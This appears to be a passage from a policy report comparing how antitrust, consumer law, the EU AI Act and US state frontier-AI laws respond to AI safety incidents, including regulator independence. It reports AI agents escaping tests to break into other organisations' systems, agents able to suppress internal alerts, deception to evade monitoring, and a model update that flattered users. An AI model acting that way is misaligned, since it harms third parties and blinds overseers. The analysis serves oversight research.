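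Only a statute can reliably protect an agreement to slow down from every kind of American plaintiff. Congress could exempt agreements that meet set conditions, such as government approval, published minutes and an expiry date. The best argument for doing so is that the *Professional Engineers* ruling left such exceptions to Congress. But exemptions tend to stay in force after the reasons for them have gone, and developers who meet to discuss pace may also discuss prices. Hanley and Rao would rather structure safety talks without an exemption. An American exemption would also not change Article 101, so a pause that affected European customers could still break EU law.

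Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already provides a limited mechanism for such agreements. It lets federal officials sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must first consult the FTC chair and find that no option less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the agreement then have a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Using it for AI would require support from the administration, which has so far treated the companies' request with contempt.

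Miller is right that companies already have room to share safety findings, and probably right that they can work together on safety standards. But companies that want an enforceable limit on the pace of AI development need something from the government.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a mathematical version of the argument for slowing down together. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would hit everyone.

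A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's skill, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by a gap of *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*. This does not pay if the expected reward from overtaking is no greater than the reward from letting the leader win:

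*s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, or full safety if that figure is above 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

In another version no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. If there are *n* teams and skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, each chooses a safety level of 1/(*n* × *e*), again up to a maximum of 1. At *e* = 1, the two versions give these average risks:

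| Number of teams | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk of disaster if everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them both raise the danger. More surprisingly, so does more information, because teams that know the race is close cut safety more than teams that can only guess. The antitrust rule against exchanging sensitive plans could therefore make everyone safer. Published capability scores like Anthropic's could make a race worse unless the companies also agreed on limits.

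The percentages come from the chosen settings and are not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, whereas real developers release a new AI model every few months and several make money. It also has no customers who could leave a careless team for a careful one.

### Evidence from other industries

Vehicle emissions testing shows how customers can make the problem worse. In New York State, drivers choose which private garage tests their car, and they want it to pass even though other people breathe the exhaust. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues examined about 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. The study is observational, so garages with many competitors might differ in other ways, but the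 loss of customers whose cars failed supports the explanation that competition made garages lenient.

Competition can also improve safety, as it did among American hospitals. In *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (2000), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly heart attack patients. They predicted each patient's choice of hospital from distance, so that a good hospital's popularity would not distort their measure of competition. In 1991, patients in the least competitive areas were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the most competitive areas. Medicare, the public insurance programme, fixed the price for each type of treatment, so hospitals had to attract patients in other ways, including by giving better care.

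In the hospital study, the customers were at risk, whereas the exhaust fumes put other people at risk. Frontier AI poses both kinds of risk. A chatbot that deletes files hurts the customer, while an agent that escapes from a test mainly hurts strangers.

### Evidence from AI companies

Developers acknowledge competitive pressure in their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but the company must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and remain more protective than the rival. Google cautions in its February 2025 framework that its recommended safeguards will protect society only if all relevant developers adopt similar ones. These clauses show that the companies expect competition to affect their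 choices, but not that any of them has yet released a more dangerous model because of it.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, down from several months in the past. People familiar with the work blamed pressure to release quickly. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, so the shorter time does not by itself prove that the tests were worse.

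Employees describe the same problem. Those who signed the July statement said "intense competitive pressure" kept any single company from slowing down, Axios reported. They know the companies well, but the statement also suits their employers, because it presents a company's decision to keep going as something its rivals forced on it.

Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety, through what he calls a "race to the top". In his November essay he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always took more interest in the practice. He adds that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. His account is anecdotal and he has a company to promote, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of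 researchers.

The spread of safety frameworks fits his account. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the British government had asked developers for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so imitation was not the only cause.

Customer pressure has worked both for and against safety. In April 2025, user complaints helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, so many users missed the model's warmth that the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

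The best recent example of a race to the top concerns work inside the laboratory, where competition should help least. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the access employees have, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI within hours. But OpenAI was already under legal pressure over the Hugging Face attack, which gave it other reasons to agree.

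## Consumer law compared with laws written for frontier AI

Consumer law mostly applies after a company has misled or hurt someone, whereas a law written for frontier AI can set rules in advance for how every developer assesses risks and when it reports accidents. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 were already in force when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Officials responded to the same incidents under both kinds of law, so the two can be compared.

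### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Act's heaviest duties for model developers cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to the Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties have applied since August 2025.

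A voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers, academics and campaigners, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must write a safety framework before releasing a model and judge whether the risks are acceptable before continuing development or deployment.

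The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand information, access models, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million, less than a third of the maximum fine for a competition offence.

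Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), officials can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it. They can inspect and alter the model's internal state while using it, and can make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. The FTC Act does not mention experiments on a model.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market before it opens formal proceedings. It must make a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act, and there must be a risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest. Interim measures in a competition case require a threat to competition instead.

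Under the implementing regulation, the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, can restrict models from the European market, although Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex (2026) that it could not. He added, fairly, that such a power might not matter if people could still reach the model on the internet.

### What the American state laws require

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must:

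- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, including a summary of their risk assessments
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from using models internally
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger
- avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their framework.

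Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, 400 times the maximum under the state's Unfair Competition Law. A developer violates SB 53 if it breaks its own published safety framework, so the state does not have to show that any customer read the framework or cared about it. That removes two of the obstacles to a deception case based on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Vague wording is still a problem, as OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

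New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois law, SB 315, adds yearly independent audits from 2028. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), notes that the Illinois law expressly covers development, but that the main disclosure duties in these American laws depend on deployment.

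### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

All three state laws define a critical safety incident in the same way (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Three of the four categories require actual harm, starting with bodily injury, and nobody was physically hurt at Hugging Face. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

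The attack may not fit that category either. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so that condition is arguably met. But it was unclear in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had just used every available means to solve the task. According to the paper, the risk of catastrophe is the hardest condition to meet, because the financial damage was limited. OpenAI later disclosed that agents inside the company could suppress alerts, which may bring other incidents closer to the definition.

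The frontier AI laws in three states may therefore not have required a report on the best-known frontier AI accident. When an incident must be reported, the report needs little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of unexpected or revealing incidents before anyone is hurt, and letting officials update the categories of incidents that must be reported.

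European law probably did better. The text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* requires developers to tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay". DLA Piper (2025) notes that these include serious harm to health or property and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, but that many of the terms are vague. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office. Foo (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission by 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers began.

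### The AI Office's inquiry

The AI Office began by sending developers broad information requests, which the Commission confirmed in late August. MLex put the number at more than 30. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, later said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the AI Office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

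In October the inquiry focused on the summer's break-ins. The European Commission convened its panel of independent scientific experts on 9 October to discuss loss of control. The experts were concerned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both of them requests for information. It also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

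Stanciuc reported on 6 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission said then that it was still assessing the companies' replies, and no later step is known. If it issues preliminary findings, each company will have at least 21 days to respond. The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these incidents in July, before the Commission gained the power to fine companies under these rules on 2 August. They may argue that it cannot punish them for conduct before that date. Another intrusion by OpenAI's models, into a German website, came to light around the start of September, but the same argument would apply unless the intrusion happened after 2 August.

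### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

A more serious defence is that the Act does not cover laboratory work. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, quotes an exemption saying that the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. Scannell told Euronews that this "very clearly" excludes testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes.

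The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An official told Euronews that the Commission would not police the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An escaped agent is in the real world, but OpenAI had not planned to test it there.

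Internal use may be a firmer basis for a case. The Commission told MLex that using a model inside the company might count as placing it on the market, depending on the circumstances. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that models kept in-house are outside the Act. Apollo Research reads the exemption as covering only the period before any deployment, including internal deployment. On that reading, the AI Office would need to find out what else OpenAI did with its research model. If staff were already using it to write software or build other models, OpenAI could hardly say it was only testing the model.

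The Commission would also have an easier case over any model that was already on sale. Arnold and Llerena describe the attackers as agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. Stanciuc reported that the Commission could also argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. That argument would target poor preparation rather than the escape itself, but the companies would still invoke the research exemption.

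Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that judging incidents case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption covers escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argued against reading the exemption as creating a "regulatory black hole". Uuk's reading fits the Act's purpose better than Scannell's, but judges may hesitate to uphold a large fine under a broad reading that the Commission developed after the incidents.

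### The regimes side by side

| | US consumer law | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York and Illinois laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A misleading claim or an unfair practice | A suspected breach, a complaint or an alert from the expert panel | A missing or broken framework, a false statement or an unreported incident | Similar failures, from January 2027 |
| Unreleased models | No ruling yet; California's suit raises the question | Disputed | Covers catastrophic risks from internal use | Partly; Illinois expressly covers development |
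| Duty to report | No general duty | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Same definition; 72 hours in New York |
| Access to evidence | Subpoenas and testimony; California says OpenAI withheld records | Documents and the model itself | Published reports, brief incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Similar; yearly outside audits in Illinois from 2028 |
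| Speed after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July | States' warning letter after 14 days; eight states' suits after 85; California's after 118 | Briefings within 10 days; first requests within about 40; no proceedings by 6 December | No known enforcement | Not yet in force |
| Maximum sanction | $2,500 per violation in California; $53,088 for breaking an FTC order; court orders to change conduct | €15 million or 3% of turnover, if higher; limits on sale | $1 million per violation | In New York, $1 million, then $3 million |
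| Who sets the technical standard | A judge, or the parties to a settlement | Outside experts, through a code the Commission approved | The developer, in its framework | The developer; auditors will check in Illinois |

The AI Act's clearest advantage over consumer law is access to evidence. If the Act applies, European officials can examine the model that escaped, while California is still trying to get the logs. The Act also gave OpenAI and Anthropic a regulator to brief in July, though the companies may have wanted to make a good impression just before the regulator's powers began.

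Eight states had sued OpenAI under consumer law before the Commission opened any proceedings, but by early December no binding decision on the incidents had been made under either kind of law. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI Act, because the Commission's powers began 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

Although SB 53 was in force throughout, Rob Bonta, who enforces it, based California's suit on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. One reason may be that SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Another may be that it mainly provides for penalties, while the older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models. SB 53 therefore does not replace those laws, even for the kind of danger legislators had in mind.

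### Whether AI-specific law makes consumer law redundant

SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois address catastrophes. SB 53's threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Encouraging one teenager to harm himself, or giving bad medical advice, falls far below that. Most of what the eight states allege about ChatGPT would remain a matter for consumer law even if every state copied SB 53.

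AI-specific laws can also supply evidence for consumer cases. A report a developer must publish with a new model describes tests it says it has already run, so an authority could challenge a false report as a misstatement of fact if it mattered to customers.

In Europe, the Code of Practice could serve a similar purpose if a developer tells consumers that it follows the Code and then breaks it. OpenAI says on a customer help page that its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with legal requirements, including the Code. A national consumer authority might treat that as a claim to follow the Code, but it would have to show that the page influenced ordinary consumers, not just companies' lawyers.

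Incident reports are harder to use because most are confidential. California's attorney general can see reports made under SB 53, but Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what officials may share about companies' internal use of models. The Commission has assured developers that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. But a developer that expects each report to lead to a consumer lawsuit has a reason to decide that an incident was not "serious".

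A developer could also argue that it cannot have acted unfairly because it followed SB 53. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of care but not a complete defence, because legislators often set only a minimum. The argument would be weak where the developer had written the standard it followed.

Evidence from a consumer-law case can also help a state enforce a frontier AI law. California learned of more than 80 losses of control through its consumer-law investigation. If documents from the lawsuit show that some were reportable under SB 53 and OpenAI did not report them, the state could seek up to $1 million for each. Few are likely to qualify, since SB 53's definition may not even cover the Hugging Face attack. If 80 did, the maximum would be $80 million, or 200 times the $400,000 possible under the Unfair Competition Law.

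## Whether the agencies are independent and equipped enough

Consumer law and the newer AI laws both let officials decide which developer to investigate and how aggressively to pursue it. TechFreedom and other sceptics fear that politics will shape these decisions, and some supporters of enforcement doubt that officials have the skill to make them well. In the United States, the fear of political influence has grown since June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will.

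### The president's control of the FTC

Congress gave the FTC five commissioners, no more than three from one party, and let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these faults. He wrote that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*.

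Slaughter sued and won in the lower court, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court provisionally let the dismissal stand. Justice Elena Kagan warned in dissent that the president could "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains that Chief Justice John Roberts held that Congress cannot shield the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from dismissal.

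The practical change may be smaller than the legal one. The law firm Weil points out that the White House already had significant influence over the FTC's priorities, and that the old protection mainly gave the party out of power a voice. That voice could matter in an AI case, because a minority commissioner sees the confidential file and can publish a dissent, as Andrew Ferguson did over Rytr when Democrats ran the agency. The FTC now has no opposition commissioner to object if it drops its investigation of a favoured developer or settles for very little.

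The Justice Department never had this kind of independence, and a former official has described political interference in one of its merger cases. Roger Alford, a deputy in the Antitrust Division whom the department fired in July 2025, said that well-connected lobbyists had secured the settlement that let Hewlett Packard Enterprise buy Juniper Networks. The department denied this. The division's head, Gail Slater, left in February 2026, a few months before Stanley Woodward began supervising the division.

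### Ferguson's two jobs

Ferguson chairs the FTC and co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, a White House group. In October, the group told the industry to report incidents immediately. Curi reported that the group was responding to Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. The following week, the FTC sent Anthropic its civil investigative demand. Ferguson helps make the administration's AI policy while leading an agency that is investigating whether companies covered by that policy broke the law.

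Holding both jobs could help the public, because a chair with the president's support can get quick answers from companies. But a developer may wonder whether cooperating with the White House on something else will make the FTC go easier on it. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation became public one day after AI executives signed the voluntary safety accord, and that Trump had supported self-regulation after meeting them. The timing could mean that the agency was acting independently of the president, or that the White House wanted to keep pressure on the companies.

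It is also unclear when and why the investigation began. Constantin notes that a senior FTC official told the New York Post in late September that Ferguson had started it "a few weeks ago". The official also told the Post that it began before the Hugging Face incident in July. Those statements are hard to reconcile, and the FTC has not said what prompted the investigation.

A court might intervene if Ferguson appeared to have prejudged a case. In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order because the chairman had given a speech that seemed to prejudge a case pending before him. But that rule applies when commissioners act as judges in the agency's own proceedings. It gives a company little help during an investigation, or when the FTC sues in federal court, where the commissioners don't decide the case.

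### The executive order on state AI laws

The clearest example of a president directing the FTC's approach to AI is Executive Order 14365. Trump issued it on 11 December 2025, telling the agency to explain within 90 days how the FTC Act applies when state laws require developers to alter a model's truthful outputs. The FTC published a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, 202 days after the order, and took comments until the end of the month. The vote was 2–0, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

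The FTC argued that a company may deceive its customers if it secretly steers a model towards an ideological goal at the expense of accuracy. It said false answers caused by technical limits do not by themselves raise concerns under section 5. It also argued that the FTC Act overrides Colorado's AI law where the two conflict, because the state's ban on discriminatory outcomes might push companies to make their models less accurate (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026)). Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed those rules.

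Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) told the FTC that the statement would violate the First Amendment because officials would judge which outputs are accurate enough. They argued that no model has a neutral starting point to return to, since developers make choices at every stage of training. They warned that a later commission could use the same power over a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. CyberScoop observed that the FTC had ignored Elon Musk's admitted interventions in Grok's answers and mentioned Grok only in a footnote citing an advertisement.

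This dispute also affects safety. The three groups accept that the FTC can police companies' security claims, and a case over a developer's safety promises would rest on that power. If the agency loses credibility over ideological steering, companies will find it easier to portray a sound safety case as political too. A state rule that made chatbots withhold accurate weapon-making instructions would also alter truthful outputs. The FTC's argument would probably not apply to such a rule if the developer disclosed it, but a developer that disliked the rule might try the argument anyway.

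A policy statement does not bind judges, and the FTC is not known to have adopted a final version by early December. State Attorneys General (2026) urged the FTC not to adopt one, arguing that the agency misunderstood how state and federal consumer law fit together. The FTC Act has coexisted with state consumer statutes for decades, so the proposal is a weak defence for OpenAI in the states' lawsuits.

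### METR and the Media Matters case

The FTC has not publicly explained why its investigation includes METR. Press accounts do not make clear whether METR is a suspect or a witness. Capelouto and Gold wrote that the agency was investigating the laboratories and "a prominent safety watchdog", while Constantin wrote only that the FTC planned to request information from METR.

METR would more naturally be a witness than a defendant, since it says it works with developers on evaluations and incident investigations. The FTC might also want to know how independent these evaluations are, because developers cite them as evidence of safety. Suing METR would be difficult because section 5 of the FTC Act generally does not cover genuine charities, but the FTC can demand evidence from almost anyone who may have it.

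Even a demand made for good reasons could discourage outside evaluation. Evaluators depend on developers for access that no law guarantees. If a company thinks the FTC may obtain everything it shows an evaluator, its lawyers have a reason to reduce access or to stop staff from writing candidly. Answering a long demand also takes time from people who would otherwise be testing models. A request limited to METR's correspondence with the companies under investigation would do less damage than one for all its unpublished tests, which lose their value if developers see them.

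An earlier FTC demand shows how broad such requests can be. In 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, reported that advertisements on Musk's X were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts. In May 2025 the FTC demanded material from Media Matters on its editorial methods, finances and contacts. It also demanded all the group's studies of social-media advertising and the "data sets and code" needed to replicate them (D.C. Circuit 2025).

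Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand that August, finding that Media Matters was likely to show that the FTC would not have issued it without a retaliatory motive, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*. That October an appeals court refused, two to one, to suspend her order. Judge Justin Walker, dissenting, called the evidence of retaliation "sparse", and the FTC warned that the order could endanger government investigations more broadly, according to Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight*.

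The FTC settled the case in May 2026. According to Media Matters (2026), the agency withdrew the demand and promised never to issue a similar one to the group. Because of the settlement, the appeals court never gave a final ruling on when a demand becomes retaliation.

Media Matters won after almost a year, but few recipients of an agency's demand could expect the same result. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation calls it "almost unheard of" for a court to block a demand before the agency has tried to enforce it. Losing in court does not always stop the FTC, either. Techdirt's *andrew ferguson*, a collection of critical posts, reports that the FTC sued a transgender health charity in June 2026, a month after a federal court found the agency's investigation of the group unconstitutional.

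METR's position looks different so far, because no public evidence links its inclusion to anything it has published, and the FTC has an obvious reason to question people who have tested the models. OpenAI and Anthropic would also struggle to prove retaliation, because their own disclosures of break-ins give the agency an ordinary reason to investigate. They would need evidence, like Media Matters had, that officials wanted to punish them for what they said.

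### Pressure on Britain and the EU

The British government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, in January 2025 because it wanted the authority to do more for economic growth. His interim successor, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business. In May the government told the CMA in a formal "strategic steer" to support growth and investment. The CMA must take account of the steer, but ministers cannot use it to dictate the outcome of a case.

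Six weeks after Gurr's appointment, the CMA ended its Microsoft and OpenAI inquiry. The campaign group Foxglove found the timing suspicious, but officials, not the chair, decide first-stage merger cases, and the CMA published detailed reasons. It has since imposed binding rules on Google and proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status, so it seems unlikely that ministers have stopped it from acting against large technology companies. They could still have made it less willing to open cases, and nobody outside the CMA can count the ones it decided not to open.

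The European Commission faces pressure from the US government. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business the following month, he threatened a trade investigation. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from the United States for his part in the EU's rules on online content.

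The Commission has kept acting against American companies. In June 2026 it ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp, and that summer it began questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. But the trade commissioner reportedly held up the Google fine for several days during tariff talks, so trade pressure can at least affect timing. That pressure would probably be greater in a case that kept a leading American model off the European market.

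### Elected attorneys general

The White House cannot dismiss state attorneys general, but voters choose them in 43 states, and winning a case against an unpopular company can help their careers. Six of the eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October held elections for attorney general 20 days later. That timing does not make the allegations false. California also elected an attorney general that November, but it did not sue until two weeks after the vote.

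Elections may affect which cases states bring more than how honestly they bring them. Parents readily understand a claim that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself, but a badly sealed sandbox is harder to explain in a campaign advertisement, even if it poses the larger danger. The October suits focus mostly on consumers and children, and less on testing. Legal fees can have the same effect, because outside law firms that work for states often take a share of the money they win, and changing a laboratory's procedures doesn't bring in any.

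### Staff, money and time

Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that the FTC's staff had fallen from about 1,315 to about 1,220 since the previous autumn, and that he planned to reduce it to about 1,100. The agency asked for $383.6 million for fiscal year 2026, down from $425.7 million. OpenAI took in the requested amount about every 11 days in 2025, while the FTC has to cover mergers, fraud and privacy across the whole economy.

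Departures have also left the FTC and the Justice Department with less experienced and more hesitant staff, according to Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant*. A former chief of the Antitrust Division said that applicants no longer needed the substantial record it used to require, and presented this as good news for young lawyers. Less experienced lawyers would be at a disadvantage in a case against a developer's very experienced defence team.

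The FTC set up an Office of Technology in 2023, with only about a dozen specialists at first. The CMA has a larger data and technology unit, with several dozen data scientists, engineers and other experts, though in 2025 it planned to cut about a tenth of its workforce. These specialists can analyse search rankings or the flow of users between chatbots. But to judge whether a sandbox can contain hundreds of capable agents, the agencies need experts whom developers also want to hire, and most American federal salaries are capped below $200,000 a year. An agency can hire consultants for a case, but many of the best qualified have worked for the companies under investigation.

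Inquiries into AI have varied widely in length:

| Inquiry | Opened | Result by early December 2026 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission: rival chatbots on WhatsApp | December 2025 | Temporary order in June 2026; no final decision | 6 months to the order |
| Italy's AGCM: DeepSeek's warnings | June 2025 | Binding commitments in January 2026 | 7 months |
| FTC: cloud partnerships | January 2024 | Staff report in January 2025 | 12 months |
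| CMA: Microsoft and OpenAI | December 2023 | No new merger, March 2025 | 15 months |
| CMA: Google search | January 2025 | Rule on publishers' content in June 2026 | 17 months |
| FTC: companion chatbots | September 2025 | No known findings | 15 months so far |
| FTC: ChatGPT and consumer harm | By July 2023 | No known case or closure | At least 41 months so far |

The two quickest results were a temporary order and a set of promises, neither of which required the authority to prove a violation. More staff would speed up the slower inquiries, but part of the delay exists because companies have a right to see the evidence and answer it.

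### Whether many enforcers make up for one another

One reply to these worries is that a developer cannot win over every authority. If the White House stopped the FTC's investigation, California and the eight other states could continue their suits, and the European Commission could pursue its own inquiry. The group of states is already bipartisan. In the WhatsApp dispute, authorities in Italy, Brazil and the EU all acted against Meta, so a delay in one place did not protect the company everywhere.

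Having many enforcers protects best against neglect. If each of 50 attorneys general independently has a 10% chance of bringing a well-founded case in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. But having many enforcers also makes abuse more likely. If each has a 2% chance of bringing a politically motivated case, the chance of at least one such case is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Both figures are too high because real attorneys general copy one another and share lawyers, but adding enforcers still increases the risk of abuse.

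Courts can dismiss the bad cases. By August 2026 Reuters had counted 75 rulings against the Trump administration in 93 First Amendment cases, according to Reason's *ABC's victory is the latest in a long line of judicial rebukes* (2026). But a small evaluator might run out of money before a court rules. A judge can also stop an unjustified investigation far more easily than order an agency to begin a justified one.

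Having many enforcers does not make up for a lack of skill. Confidentiality rules often prevent them from pooling evidence, and even 50 offices may not have one expert on containment among them. They could share specialists, or borrow testers from bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

A new federal regulator might have the necessary skill if Congress let it pay well and gave it continuous access to developers' tests. It would not necessarily be more independent, because after *Slaughter* the president could dismiss its leaders too if they exercised executive power. Roberts distinguished the Federal Reserve from such agencies, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), but a regulator that could halt a model's release would find it hard to claim the same exception. Congress could instead give the regulator's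 leaders less discretion, for example by requiring them to publish every audit and to act by a fixed deadline when a developer fails one.
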